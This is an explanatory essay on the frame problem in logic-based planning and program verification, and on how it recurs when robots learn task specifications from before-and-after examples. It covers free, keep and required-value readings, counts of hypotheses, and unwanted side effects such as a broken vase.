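# The frame problem in task specifications learned from before-and-after examples

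## The frame problem in planning and in task specifications

In artificial intelligence, the frame problem is the difficulty of describing what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), while working out how a program could prove in formal logic that a plan would reach its goal. A similar difficulty arises when a robot or program learns a task from before-and-after examples. Each example is a pair of recorded states of the world, one from before somebody did the task and one from after. The pair shows what changed and many things that did not. It does not indicate which of the unchanged things the task depended on, which the robot or program must preserve, and which don't matter.

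Planning researchers have largely solved the frame problem that McCarthy and Hayes described. The solutions let a program predict what will happen if it acts. A robot that learns tasks needs such predictions, but it also needs to know which of the predicted outcomes are acceptable. The planning solutions help much less with this than the similarity between the two problems suggests.

### States, actions and goals

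McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as "the complete state of the universe at an instant of time". Nobody can write down a complete situation, so they worked with partial facts about it. They used the term *fluent* for a property whose value can differ from one situation to another. Formally, a fluent is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. For example, *raining(x)* returns "true" for exactly those situations in which it is raining at place *x*. Robot learning researchers usually say *feature*, meaning one property of the world that the learner records.

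Imagine a robot that describes a kitchen with ten yes/no features: whether the cup is in the cupboard, whether the cupboard door is unlocked, whether the vase is intact, whether the plate is in the cupboard, and whether the radio is on, the window closed, the lamp on, the floor dry, the drawer shut and the cat's bowl full. A state is one assignment of values to all ten, so the kitchen has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. (The robot keeps track of its own position and of what it is holding separately.)

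In a planning program, an action consists of preconditions, which must hold for the action to work, and effects. To put a cup in a cupboard, for example, a robot must be holding the cup and standing at the cupboard, and the door must be unlocked. Afterwards, the cup is in the cupboard and the gripper is empty. The door is still unlocked, so its being unlocked is an *enabling condition*, a feature that an action needs but does not change.

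A goal describes only part of a state. "The cup is in the cupboard" specifies one feature out of ten, so 512 of the 1,024 states satisfy it, and the vase is broken in 256 of them.

### Why logic needs an axiom for every non-effect

The frame problem surfaced in a small proof about a telephone call. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to show that a person who looks up somebody's number in the phone book and then dials it will end up in conversation with them. Their premises were that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the other person is in the book and at home, that looking up a listed number gives the caller knowledge of it, and that dialling the number of somebody who is at home, on a telephone that one has, leads to a conversation. The proof fails because the dialling happens in the situation that follows the looking up, and the premises don't guarantee that the caller still has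 the telephone or that the other person is still at home by then. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the premise about looking up numbers that doing so leaves these two facts unchanged, a fix they called "quite ad hoc".

A human reader fills this gap without noticing it. In deductive logic, a conclusion follows only if it holds in every case the premises allow, and these premises allow a case in which consulting a phone book makes telephones disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example with two formulas. In one, painting an object gives it the paint's colour, and in the other, moving an object puts it in its new position. If somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the formulas imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither formula rules out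 that moving an object changes its colour.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing facts, such as the fact that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. Logicians call these frame axioms, and the problem is that there are so many of them. McCarthy and Hayes wrote that with *n* actions and *m* features, one might have to write down *mn* of them. Ten actions and 100 features make 1,000 action-feature pairs. If every action changes three features, 30 pairs need a statement of the effect and the other 970 need a statement that the feature stays the same. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in teaching slides on knowledge representation, estimate about twice as many axioms as pairs, because a yes/no feature can stay true or stay false and each case needs its own axiom.

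Some of the axioms also need conditions. In Brachman and Levesque's example, an unbroken object stays unbroken when the robot drops something, provided that the object is not the one dropped or is not fragile. Anyone who later adds an eleventh action has to go through all 100 features again.

### How planners assume that everything else stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes had already sketched a possible solution. A programmer who assigns a new value to one variable doesn't need to say that the others keep theirs, because assignment leaves them unchanged. They proposed to treat actions the same way, by attaching the features to a common frame, listing the ones each action changes, and presuming that the rest stay as they were.

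*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) presented a planning program that works by this kind of bookkeeping. A state is a list of facts. Each action's entry lists preconditions, facts to delete and facts to add. To compute the state after an action, the program makes those deletions and additions and copies every other fact. For putting the cup away, it deletes "the robot is holding the cup" and adds "the cup is in the cupboard" and "the gripper is empty". The action neither deletes nor adds facts about the vase and the lamp, so those facts stay the same. Ten actions therefore need ten short entries and no frame axioms.

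Copying gives a complete description of the next state only if the original list was complete. Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that STRIPS and the efficient planners that came after it apply only to problems in which the program can have complete information about the state of the world. They cannot handle a robot that has not yet looked into the next room, so much research went into stating the same idea in logic, which allows for partial knowledge.

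The *inertia assumption* is that a feature keeps its value unless the program has information about something that changes it. Classical logic has no direct way to express this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, and conclusions based on inertia sometimes have to be withdrawn. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the conclusion that moving an object doesn't change its colour has to be withdrawn once someone thinks of moving the object into a pot of paint. Logicians therefore built non-monotonic logics, in which new facts can cancel old conclusions. In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter proposed a rule of this kind for the frame problem: if a feature holds now, and nothing contradicts its holding after the action, conclude that it will hold.

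Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that this "frame default" remained untested and suspect for years, until work on logic programming and on satisfiability solvers (programs that search for values that make a logical formula true) vindicated it. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott had given a reason for suspicion in 1987 with a scenario now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a living target. We expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and the target to die. But a naive use of defaults also permits a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the target lives. Each story contains one violation of inertia, so a rule that only minimizes violations does not favor either one.

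Reiter's later solution, published in 1991, stays within classical logic. Its forerunner lists the actions that could have produced each kind of change, rather than what each action leaves unchanged. Schubert, in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, gives an example of this approach, which he credits to Andrew Haas: if a robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterwards, then the action was putting that object down. The same axiom implies that any other action leaves the object in the robot's grip, so it replaces many separate frame axioms.

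Reiter combined such statements with the ordinary descriptions of effects into one *successor state axiom* per feature. In Thielscher's presentation, slightly simplified, the general form is:

F(Do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

F is the feature, *s* a situation, *a* an action and Do(a, s) the situation that results from performing *a* in *s*. γ⁺ covers all the circumstances in which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ all those in which it makes F false. F holds after the action if and only if the action made it true, or it already held and the action did not make it false. The "only if" takes the place of the frame axioms. When neither γ⁺ nor γ⁻ applies, the formula reduces to F(Do(a, s)) ≡ F(s), so the feature keeps its value.

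Thielscher gives an example in which a nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies. There are two effect axioms: mixing something poisoned into a drink poisons the drink, and a living person who drinks poison ceases to live. These axioms are not enough to prove that the aunt dies, because the second applies only if she is alive when she drinks, and neither implies that she is still alive after the milk is poured. The successor state axiom for being alive lets us prove this. In the example, no action brings anyone to life, so γ⁺ is empty, and the only way to stop living is to drink something poisoned. Pouring milk is not drinking, so the aunt is still alive when she drinks the tea, and the effect axioms then imply that she dies.

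The axiom for the kitchen's vase has the same form. None of the robot's actions mends a vase, and γ⁻ covers any actions that knock it over. For 100 features, we need 100 such axioms, whereas the naive method needed about 1,000.

Reasoning with fewer axioms can still take a lot of computation. Thielscher separates the representational frame problem, the effort of specifying non-effects, from the inferential frame problem, the effort of computing them. Successor state axioms in Reiter's form solve only the representational problem. To work out the values of nine features at the end of a six-step plan from their values at the start, a program has to carry each feature through each step, which takes 54 separate axiom applications. Thielscher's remedy is a calculus that updates a whole state at once, even when the program has only partial information about it.

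All these methods also assume that the modeller has listed every way a feature can change, which nobody can do for a real kitchen. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, accepts that frame axioms are not strictly true of the real world and treats them as useful approximations, each valid in some large share of cases. In the worst case the errors add up, so a conclusion that needs nine persistence rules, each valid in 99% of cases, is sure to hold in at least 91%. This is tolerable for predicting effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

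Philosophers have borrowed the term "frame problem" for the wider question of how a robot can work out which of its beliefs to revise after an action without checking them all. For example, when a robot lifts a tea-cup out of a cupboard, it may also move a spoon resting in the cup. Limiting the check to relevant beliefs does not help much, because relevance depends on whether the robot is making tea or cleaning the cupboard.

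### When "nothing else changes" is a requirement

Programmers met the frame problem in another form. They often specify a procedure with a precondition, which must hold when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. For example, the postcondition for withdrawing money from a bank account might be that the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount withdrawn. A program that reduces the balance correctly but also empties every other account in the bank satisfies this specification. The writer intended the other accounts to stay unchanged, but has to state this explicitly.

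Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *"And nothing else"*, traced the length and clumsiness of many formal specifications to the fact that the usual style cannot express that a procedure changes only what the specification says it changes. They found the difficulty worst in object-oriented programs with inheritance, where one type of object takes over the procedures of another. For example, if savings accounts gain a field for the interest rate, every procedure they inherit from ordinary accounts needs another clause saying that the interest rate stays the same. The paper relates this problem to the older frame problem in artificial intelligence.

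More than twenty years later, in *Framing the frame problem*, Meyer (2015) counted framing among the most vexing open problems in verifying object-oriented programs. He proposed a method that infers the frame specification from the postcondition, so that nobody has to write it, and then separately computes which properties the program actually changes.

In a planner, "nothing else changes" is a claim about the world, while in a specification it is a requirement on the program. If the vase breaks although the planner's frame axioms imply that it will not, the axioms are wrong and need correcting. If the program empties the other bank accounts, the fault is in the program, and the clause about those accounts still holds as a requirement. A *frame condition* is a requirement that some feature keep the value it had before the task.

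Planning languages in the STRIPS tradition treat a feature left out of an action's description as unchanged by the action, but allow a feature left out of a goal's description to take any value. In a standard exercise for planning programs, a robot with two grippers is in room A with two balls, and the goal is for the first ball to be in room B. A plan that carries both balls to room B satisfies the goal as well as one that carries only the first. The planner correctly predicts where the second ball will end up, but this prediction doesn't affect whether the plan counts as a success.

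### Learning the task from examples

In the bank and two-room examples, a person wrote the specification and could have added a clause. *Programming by demonstration* means teaching a robot or a program by showing it the task instead of writing code, so the learner has to work out the *task specification* for itself. A task specification is a rule that determines which outcomes count as doing the task, and it can be a goal, a constraint or a reward function. The *demonstrator* is the person whose behaviour or results the learner observes. Sometimes the learner watches the whole performance. With the least information, it sees only a before-and-after example.

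A *reward function* assigns a number to states or steps, and the robot chooses the behaviour with the highest total. Unlike a yes/no goal, a reward function can express degrees and trade-offs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts from the rewards and searches for good behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, usually on the assumption that the behaviour is more or less good.

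In the earlier example of the kitchen with ten features, suppose the robot receives a single before-and-after example. The cup is on the table in the first state and in the cupboard in the second. The other nine features have the same values in both states: the cupboard door is unlocked, the vase intact, the plate in the cupboard, the radio on, the window closed, the lamp on, the floor dry, the drawer shut and the cat's bowl full. The next day the cup is on the table again, and the robot has to put it away. It can take a four-step route, on which it will knock over the vase, or a six-step route that avoids it.

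Suppose the robot has a perfect model of its own actions, with a successor state axiom for every feature. It can then prove that the vase will break on the short route and survive on the long one. If the robot has learned the goal "the cup is in the cupboard", both routes reach it, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan takes the four steps. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change made by the robot that the specification did not ask for. (The term covers harmless changes too; shutting an open drawer on the way past would also be one.)

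The same problem arises with rewards. If the robot earns 10 points for putting a cup in the cupboard and loses 1 for each step, the short route earns 6 points and the long one 4. Subtracting 3 points for a broken vase lowers the short route's total to 3, so the robot takes the long one. The penalty must exceed 2 points to make the long route better, but the before-and-after example contains no figure for the vase, or even any sign that it should have one.

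The robot could instead turn all nine unchanged features into frame conditions. It would then spare the vase, but it would also have to protect the radio, so a plan during which the radio turns off would count as a failure however well the robot delivered the cup. The demonstrator may have wanted that, or may not have noticed that the radio was playing. The recorded pair does not distinguish the radio from the vase or the lock, because each has the same value before and after the task.

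## What a before-and-after example leaves undetermined

In the kitchen example, nine features had the same value before and after the demonstrator put the cup away. For each of them, the recorded pair fits all three possible requirements on the outcome, including no requirement at all.

### Free, keep or required value

The plate, for instance, was in the cupboard before and after the task. If its position is *free*, the plate can end up anywhere. If the correct reading is *keep*, the plate must end up where it started, which makes its position a frame condition. If the correct reading is *required value*, the plate must end up in the cupboard wherever it started, perhaps because the demonstrator wanted all the crockery put away. Its position is then an *already-satisfied goal condition*, a value that the task requires and the feature happened to have at the start.

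The readings come apart on a day when the plate starts on the table. The entries below are the places where the plate may end up:

| Plate at the start | Free | Keep | Required value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cupboard | anywhere | in the cupboard | in the cupboard |
| On the table | anywhere | on the table | in the cupboard |

If the plate starts on the table, a robot that has learned "keep" will put away only the cup, while one that has learned "required value" will put both away. As long as the plate starts in the cupboard, the two readings allow the same outcomes, so a robot could work for months before anyone noticed that it had learned the wrong one.

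People often leave such requirements out of their instructions. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that preferences are easy to forget when the environment already satisfies them. The vase may be intact because everyone in the house walks around it, but someone giving an instruction about cups is unlikely to think of the vase.

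"Keep" can also mean two things. Suppose the cat empties its bowl while the robot is carrying the cup. Taken literally, "keep" requires a full bowl at the end, so the robot has to refill it or hold off the cat. A milder meaning forbids only changes that the robot causes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses the literal meaning as a penalty on the distance between the present state and the initial one. It warns that a robot with this penalty would resist every source of change, including other agents' actions. It suggests instead comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. The bowl in the recorded pair was full both times, which fits either meaning. From here on, "keep" has its literal meaning.

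Whether a feature is an enabling condition is a separate question, because enabling conditions concern how an action works, while the three readings concern which outcomes are acceptable. A robot that finds the cupboard door locked must unlock it under any reading. Afterwards, it must lock the door again under "keep", leave it unlocked under "required value", and may do either under "free". A before-and-after example can hide an enabling condition. If the demonstrator unlocks the door, puts the cup in and locks the door again, both recorded states show a locked door. Researchers have developed separate algorithms for finding enabling conditions, which is part of learning how actions work.

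### Counting the specifications that fit

Each of the nine unchanged features has three readings, so 3⁹ = 19,683 goal specifications fit the single example. This count assumes that the cup must end up in the cupboard, but the example does not establish that either, since the cup's position could also be free. Allowing for this doubles the count to 39,366 and adds a specification that every possible outcome satisfies.

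Any subset of the nine features could also be enabling conditions, meaning features necessary for the action. There are 2⁹ = 512 such subsets, which gives 10,077,696 combinations of a goal specification with a set of enabling conditions.

In machine learning, the *version space* is the set of all hypotheses that fit the examples seen so far. Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* illustrates it with a man called Aldo, who enjoys his favourite water sport only on some days. Each day is described by six attributes, including the sky, the air temperature and the wind. For each attribute, a hypothesis requires one value, accepts any value or accepts none. Of the 973 distinct hypotheses, six remain after three days that Aldo enjoyed and one that he did not. The most specific is that he enjoys sunny, warm days with a strong wind, and the two most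 general are that he enjoys any sunny day and that he enjoys any warm day.

A day is a single state, so Aldo's problem has no counterpart to "keep". If we described only the final state of the kitchen, each unchanged feature would be either free or required, and 512 specifications would fit. The other 19,171 exist because a task specification can also compare the final state with the initial one.

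The chapter stresses that the choice of hypothesis form determines what the program can ever learn. Allowing only three readings is such a choice, and it excludes some reasonable wishes. The vase's owner may want an intact vase to stay intact but not mind whether someone mends a broken one. "Keep" would forbid mending it, and "required value" would demand it. Adding a fourth reading for every feature, which allows this kind of one-way change, raises the number of hypotheses from 19,683 to 4⁹ = 262,144. Conditions that link two features, such as "the radio must be off if the window is open", would raise it further.

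### Which further examples separate the readings

More examples help only if they differ from the first in the right way. The next table lists the readings of the plate's position that remain after one more example. The last column is for examples the demonstrator marked as failures, on the assumption that the plate was the only thing wrong.

| Plate before → after | Readings left after a success | Readings left after a failure |
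|---|---|---|
| cupboard → cupboard | free, keep, required value | none |
| table → table | free, keep | required value |
| table → cupboard | free, required value | keep |
| cupboard → table | free | keep, required value |

Every entry in the middle column includes "free". A free feature may take any value, so successful examples can rule out "keep" and "required value" but never "free". The most permissive specification, which requires only that the cup be in the cupboard, is therefore consistent with any number of successful examples.

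Suppose in a second successful example the radio is off both before and after, the plate moves from the table to the cupboard, and the lamp goes from on to off. The other six features are the same as in the first example. The radio and the plate each have two possible readings left and the lamp has one, so 2 × 2 × 1 × 3⁶ = 2,916 specifications remain. The learner has discarded the other 85% of the original 19,683 because each contained a requirement that the new example violated. It still has no proof that any of the nine features matters.

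Mitchell's version-space algorithm has the same asymmetry. It stores only the most specific and the most general hypotheses that still fit, since all the others lie between them. Positive examples make the specific hypotheses more general, but only negative examples make the general ones more specific. After two days that Aldo enjoyed, the most general hypothesis was still that he enjoys any day at all. The one bad day replaced it with three alternatives, because that day differed from the good ones in sky, temperature and forecast, and any of these could have been the reason.

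Failures in the kitchen are ambiguous in the same way. If the demonstrator marks an outcome as bad, and both the broken vase and the silent radio are new, the learner can conclude that at least one of them matters, but not which. A failure that changed only one feature would show that the feature matters, but few people will cause damage on purpose to provide such an example.

Reward functions have a counterpart to the permissive specification. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), a paper on what it takes for a system to count as an agent, recalls a classic result that Russell (1998) and Ng and Russell (2000) discussed: a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. All behaviours earn the same total under that function, so whatever the demonstrator does is optimal. To prefer another reward function, an inverse reinforcement learning method needs a further assumption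 about the demonstrator or about which rewards are likely.

Elimination also cannot recover from a mistaken example. If the demonstrator knocks over the vase by accident and records the example as a success, the learner permanently discards both "keep" and "required value" for the vase. In Mitchell's setting, too, recording a single enjoyable day as a bad one is certain to eliminate the correct hypothesis.

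### How strongly non-change supports "keep"

Ten examples in which the vase stays intact logically rule out no more specifications than one does. Intuitively, the extra examples should still be some evidence that the demonstrator cares about the vase, because a demonstrator who didn't care might have broken it at some point. We can calculate how strong this evidence is.

Let *p* be the probability that a feature would have changed during an example if the demonstrator had not cared about it. Assume for now that a demonstrator who wants to keep the feature always manages to, and that the examples are independent. Under "keep", the probability of seeing the feature unchanged in all of *k* examples is 1. Under "free", the feature stays the same with probability 1 − *p* each time, so the probability is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

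1 / (1 − p)ᵏ = (1 / (1 − p))ᵏ

This is the factor by which the examples multiply the odds of "keep" against "free". Its size depends heavily on *p*:

| p | Ratio after 1 example | Ratio after 10 examples | Examples needed for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.87 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 459 |

Suppose that "keep" and "free" are the only candidates and that the learner initially gives "keep" a probability of 20%. After ten unchanged examples, that probability rises to 99.6% if *p* is 0.5, but only to 21.7% if *p* is 0.01.

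For most features *p* is small. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, a paper on planning with unreliable robots, observes that relatively few actions affect any given feature. The persistence rules that Juba discusses also fail only rarely. If each of the nine features has a *p* of 0.01, and they vary independently, a demonstrator who cares about none of them still has a 91% chance of producing an example in which only the cup changes. The chance that none of the nine changes in any of ten examples is 40%. Inertia therefore explains most non-change without assuming that the demonstrator has any preference.

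The inertia assumption made the planner's problem manageable, but it makes the learner's harder, because the more reliably features persist on their own, the less their persistence indicates about what anyone wants.

The value of *p* also varies between features and between situations. If the vase stands beside the direct route to the cupboard, a demonstrator who did not care about it might take that route and break it nine times out of ten, so *p* is 0.9 and a single example with an intact vase favours "keep" by a factor of 10. If the same vase stands on a high shelf, *p* is close to zero and the example gives almost no evidence. Shah and colleagues describe a room with a vase and some carpets in which the final state is informative about the vase but not about the carpets, because a person leaves the carpets the same whether or not she likes to walk on them.

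The recorded pair does not contain *p*. To estimate it, the learner needs to know how the world works and how people tend to act in it. The planner's successor state axioms help, because they imply which routes would break the vase. If the learner can also see the route, a detour around the vase is further evidence, because it took the demonstrator extra steps.

Examples in which the plate starts in the cupboard cannot separate "keep" from "required value". Both readings give a probability of 1 that the plate will be there at the end, so their ratio is 1 whatever *p* is, and adding more such examples does not change it. A single example in which the plate starts on the table can separate the two readings.

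Real demonstrators also make mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that a feature changes even though the demonstrator wanted to keep it, and *p* the probability that it changes when the demonstrator doesn't care. Each unchanged example then multiplies the odds of "keep" by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), and each changed one multiplies them by *q*/*p*. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.01, ten examples with an intact vase multiply the odds of "keep" by about 926. An eleventh in which the vase breaks reduces this factor to about 19, whereas strict elimination would have ruled out "keep". If *p* and *q* are equal, neither kind of example is evidence, because the feature is equally likely to change whether or not the demonstrator cares about it.

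Assuming that examples are independent can also exaggerate the evidence. If someone records ten examples in one afternoon with the radio on throughout, whatever kept it on during the first probably kept it on during the rest, so the ten together may provide little more evidence than one.

### How far the analogy with planning holds

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues discussed robots that cause damage while pursuing a goal, and noted the connection with the frame problem in a footnote. They explained that an objective that concerns one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest. Three years later, Shah and colleagues drew the analogy in more detail, referring to both planning and program verification. They wrote that a reward function is likely to specify the task and omit what the robot should not do. They called the omitted part the "frame properties", and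 one of their aims was to infer it automatically.

The analogy is accurate in that descriptions of actions and goals omit more than is practical to write out, so a general rule with exceptions is an attractive remedy for both.

As the bank example showed, a planner has to predict what *will* stay the same, whereas a task specification has to determine what *should*. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) describe a simulated truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. The oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The planning model represents whether each patch of ground has oil on it and how the oil gets there, so a planner can predict the whole trail. But the goal requires only that the truck reach the factory, and the direct route satisfies it. As with the kitchen robot and the vase, no improvement to the model would make the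 plan fail that goal.

A richer model can widen the gap. Klassen and colleagues argue that when people build a planning model by hand, they usually write the goal along with it and include mainly the effects that matter to that goal. A model learned from data may contain many features unknown to the person setting the goal. With 99 unchanged features instead of nine, about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ specifications would fit one example. But a planner can deliberately protect the vase only if its model has a feature that represents it, so any remedy also needs a large vocabulary.

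Different evidence bears on the two questions. A robot can test whether vases stay intact by watching vases, without knowing what anybody wants, and watching more of them improves its estimate of *p*. But a preference shows up in the data only if it makes people act differently, and a preference about vases on high shelves may never do that.

A default is also easier to justify for predictions, since inertia is correct about most features most of the time. That doesn't show that people want most unchanged features to stay as they are. Amodei and colleagues give a reason to lean towards "keep", because the present state of an environment may already reflect human preferences, which would make a random change more likely to be bad than good. This argument concerns the odds before any example is seen, and it is stronger for vases than for radios.

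The frame problem in program verification is more similar, because there too "nothing else changes" is a requirement. But its solutions depend on a programmer's choice of what to specify, and examples record no such choice. Meyer, for instance, can infer what a procedure must leave unchanged from what its postcondition mentions. By contrast, a recorded state lists features whether or not anyone cares about them, so the learner cannot treat a feature's presence or absence as a hint.

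The term "frame properties" also covers two of the readings at once. A frame axiom derives a feature's new value from its old one, so it naturally corresponds to the requirement "keep". The reward functions that Shah and colleagues infer have the form r(s) = θᵀf(s), where f(s) lists the features of the current state *s* and θ gives each a weight. These functions don't depend on earlier values, so they can express "required value" but not "keep". For comparison, Shah and colleagues also tested a penalty that does express "keep", ‖f(s) − f(s₀)‖, which measures the difference between the current features and those the robot found when it started. If the robot starts with an intact vase, both a negative weight on broken vases and the penalty on differences give it a reason not to break the vase. If the vase is already broken and the robot can mend it, the negative weight rewards the repair, but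 the penalty discourages it.

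## Choosing the features that describe the state

A negative weight on broken vases and a penalty on differences can protect the vase only if the robot records whether it is intact. Without that feature, the robot in the kitchen example has nine features and 512 recorded states, each covering two real situations, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. Eight features stay the same when the demonstrator puts the cup away, so 3⁸ = 6,561 goal specifications fit the example. The strictest requires all eight to keep their values, and the four-step route that breaks the vase still satisfies it.

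Somebody therefore has to choose the features well before the learning starts, often without knowing which tasks the robot will learn.

### Relevance depends on the task

Billing and Hellström (2010) explain in *A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration* why it is hard to choose the features that describe a state. A state space is supposed to include only the aspects of the world relevant to a task or a small set of tasks, and these are very difficult to identify if the task is unknown. A designer could try to include everything that might be of interest, but the description would become huge, and the robot would need sensors for all of it.

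Billing and Hellström say that choosing features is related to the frame problem, but they do not explain how. It most closely resembles the philosophers' version of the problem, in which the relevance of a belief depends on what the robot is trying to do. Similarly, whether to include the radio in the description of the kitchen depends on the task, which the learner is still trying to learn.

Their alternative starts from the robot's hardware. At each step the robot sends a command to its motors and receives readings from its sensors. Its *event history* at step *k* is

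ηₖ = (η₀, u₁, …, uₖ₋₁, y₁, …, yₖ)

where the *u*'s are the commands, the *y*'s are the readings and η₀ is whatever the robot presumes about the world at the start. Nobody has to decide what is relevant, because the sensors and motors determine the format, which stays the same for every task. The history also contains all the information that the robot can acquire.

The full history has a very large number of possible values. With ten yes/no readings per step, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible sequences of readings after ten steps, before counting any commands. Most never occur. In Billing and Hellström's example, a robot in a large empty box has a proximity sensor on each of its four sides, and all four are never highly active at once. Even so, a few demonstrations cover so little of the space that generalizing from them is risky. The history also contains a lot of redundant information,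 which makes it hard to extract the features that matter for a particular task. Adding a sensor changes the format of the history and affects everything the robot has already stored.

Goals are the hardest part of a task to express as event histories. In a state space, "the cup is in the cupboard" briefly states a minimum requirement. With event histories, the same goal is the set of all sequences of commands and readings that end with the cup in the cupboard, and Billing and Hellström concede that nobody can formulate it neatly. The distinction between "free", "keep" and "required value" also becomes hard to state, because the history has no entry for the plate, only sensor readings from which one might infer its location.

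They therefore add a step that converts the history into a smaller description containing only the relevant features, and acknowledge that this may sound "disturbingly similar" to a state space. The designer still makes a choice, now in the form of *bias*, the machine-learning term for any basis for preferring one generalization to another besides fit with the examples. No conversion can recover information that the sensors missed. If a hotel robot has to go to a particular door but cannot tell the doors apart, it needs a new sensor or another way to identify the door, such as working out its own location from its wheel rotations.

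Billing and Hellström also tried their approach on a Khepera, a small wheeled robot with a gripper. A teacher used a remote control to make it drive to a red cube, grip and lift the cube, carry it to a blue area and put it down. An overhead camera filmed the scene. The designers replaced the camera image with a few properties of each object, including its distance, direction, colour and type (cube or cylinder), and programmed six basic behaviours in advance, such as gripping and moving to an object.

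The single demonstration was still ambiguous. The first movement could have been towards any object, any red object, any cube or only a red cube, and the destination could have been any coloured area or only the blue one, giving eight combinations. The teacher used a dialog to pick the intended one, which was to take cubes of any colour to the blue area. The dialog could offer these choices because the behaviours had parameters for colour and type. They had none for size, so a teacher who wanted the robot to collect only small cubes would have found no suitable option. Adding size as a yes/no parameter would have provided one, but it would also have doubled the number of combinations to sixteen.

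### Response time limits how many features a program can consider

A program that works on a computer screen can read the attributes of every object directly, so sensing the state is less of a problem for it than handling change over time. *A Pure Reasoning Engine for Programming by Demonstration* (Frank, 1994) presents an inference engine for such programs that infers a description of how the state should change from examples of state.

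Frank had two main design goals. The engine had to respond quickly, because people use such programs interactively. It also had to be general enough for users to define any attribute by demonstration, with any other attribute as a parameter. For instance, the position of a button might depend on the width of its window. A screen with 20 objects of ten attributes each has 200 attributes, so there are 39,800 ways to pair an attribute with one other that might determine it.

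The easiest way to make the engine respond faster is to have it consider fewer attributes, but this makes it less general. Frank called this conflict between speed and generality intrinsic to programs that learn from examples of state, and presented an algorithm meant to respond quickly without rules of thumb that limit how many objects it examines.

The engine became part of Inference Bear, a tool for designing user interfaces through before-and-after snapshots. In *Standardizing the Representation of User Tasks*, Frank described its successor, Grizzly Bear, which also accepts negative examples. He considered snapshots practical because they leave out irrelevant steps and differences in the order of users' actions, which a tool that constantly watches the user has to handle.

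In one of his demonstrations, the learner picks the wrong feature. A designer is building a small file manager in which pressing the mouse button on an icon creates a new red folder, which should then follow the mouse. The designer shows Grizzly Bear two folders, and only the red one follows the mouse. Grizzly Bear infers that all red objects follow the mouse. Since new folders stay red after the user has placed them, dragging a second new folder also moves the first.

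The intended condition was that the folder had just been created, and its colour was only a stand-in for this. Frank fixed the problem with another demonstration, in which the folder turns black when the user releases the button. After that, only the folder being dragged is red, so the rule about red objects gives the right result. The designer had in effect used the colour to record a feature that the rule needed. Grizzly Bear also displays each inferred rule as text, so a designer who can read it may spot the mistake before testing.

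### Goals for a model that nobody wrote by hand

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, whose simulated truck left a trail of oil on its way to a factory, considered planning models that a program learns from data. Klassen and colleagues suggest six ways in which a person may end up giving such a model an incomplete goal:

1. The model correctly represents a side effect, but the person does not realize that it can happen. Someone who tells a robot to cross a room may not think of the vase in its way.
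2. The person understands both the world and the model but misjudges how they correspond. For example, the model may have a feature called "small", and the person may be wrong about how small an object has to be for it to apply.
3. The person does not know all the features in the model, and so cannot write down the complete goal.
4. The model has no feature that represents the side effect, so a goal cannot rule it out directly, even if the person sees it coming.
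5. The model wrongly implies that the side effect is impossible, and the person relies on this.
6. The person expects the planner to fill the gaps with common sense, as another human would, for instance by not injuring anyone.

This position paper argues that learned models make several of these situations more likely, partly because people who build a model by hand have to think about the part of the world it describes. Learned models may also bring planning programs to untrained users, who are more likely to expect the programs to have common sense. The paper offers no measurements of how often each situation arises.

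Teaching by example avoids some of these difficulties. Someone who shows a robot the kitchen before and after a task doesn't need to know that the robot has a feature called "small", or what it means, because the program fills in the values. But they also lose the chance to notice that a feature is missing. If they tried to write a goal about the vase, they would discover that the model has no feature for it, whereas a recorded before-and-after pair that omits the vase looks complete.

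Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in the large vocabulary of a general-purpose learned model. A planner could use the model to predict side effects that the person never thought of and try to limit them. Their experiments don't test this, because the models they used, including the one with the oil, were built by hand to include the relevant features. They ask researchers to build learning programs that capture more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires.

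### Inventing features for faster planning

Programs can learn new features from demonstrations, but what they learn depends on what the designers reward. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) worked with simulated robots whose states consist of numbers, such as the exact position of each block. A *predicate* is a yes/no feature of one or more objects. In their block-stacking example, the program starts with two predicates, whether one block is on another and whether a block is on the table. These are enough to state the goals, but a planner can't tell from them whether the gripper is empty or a block is free to be picked up.

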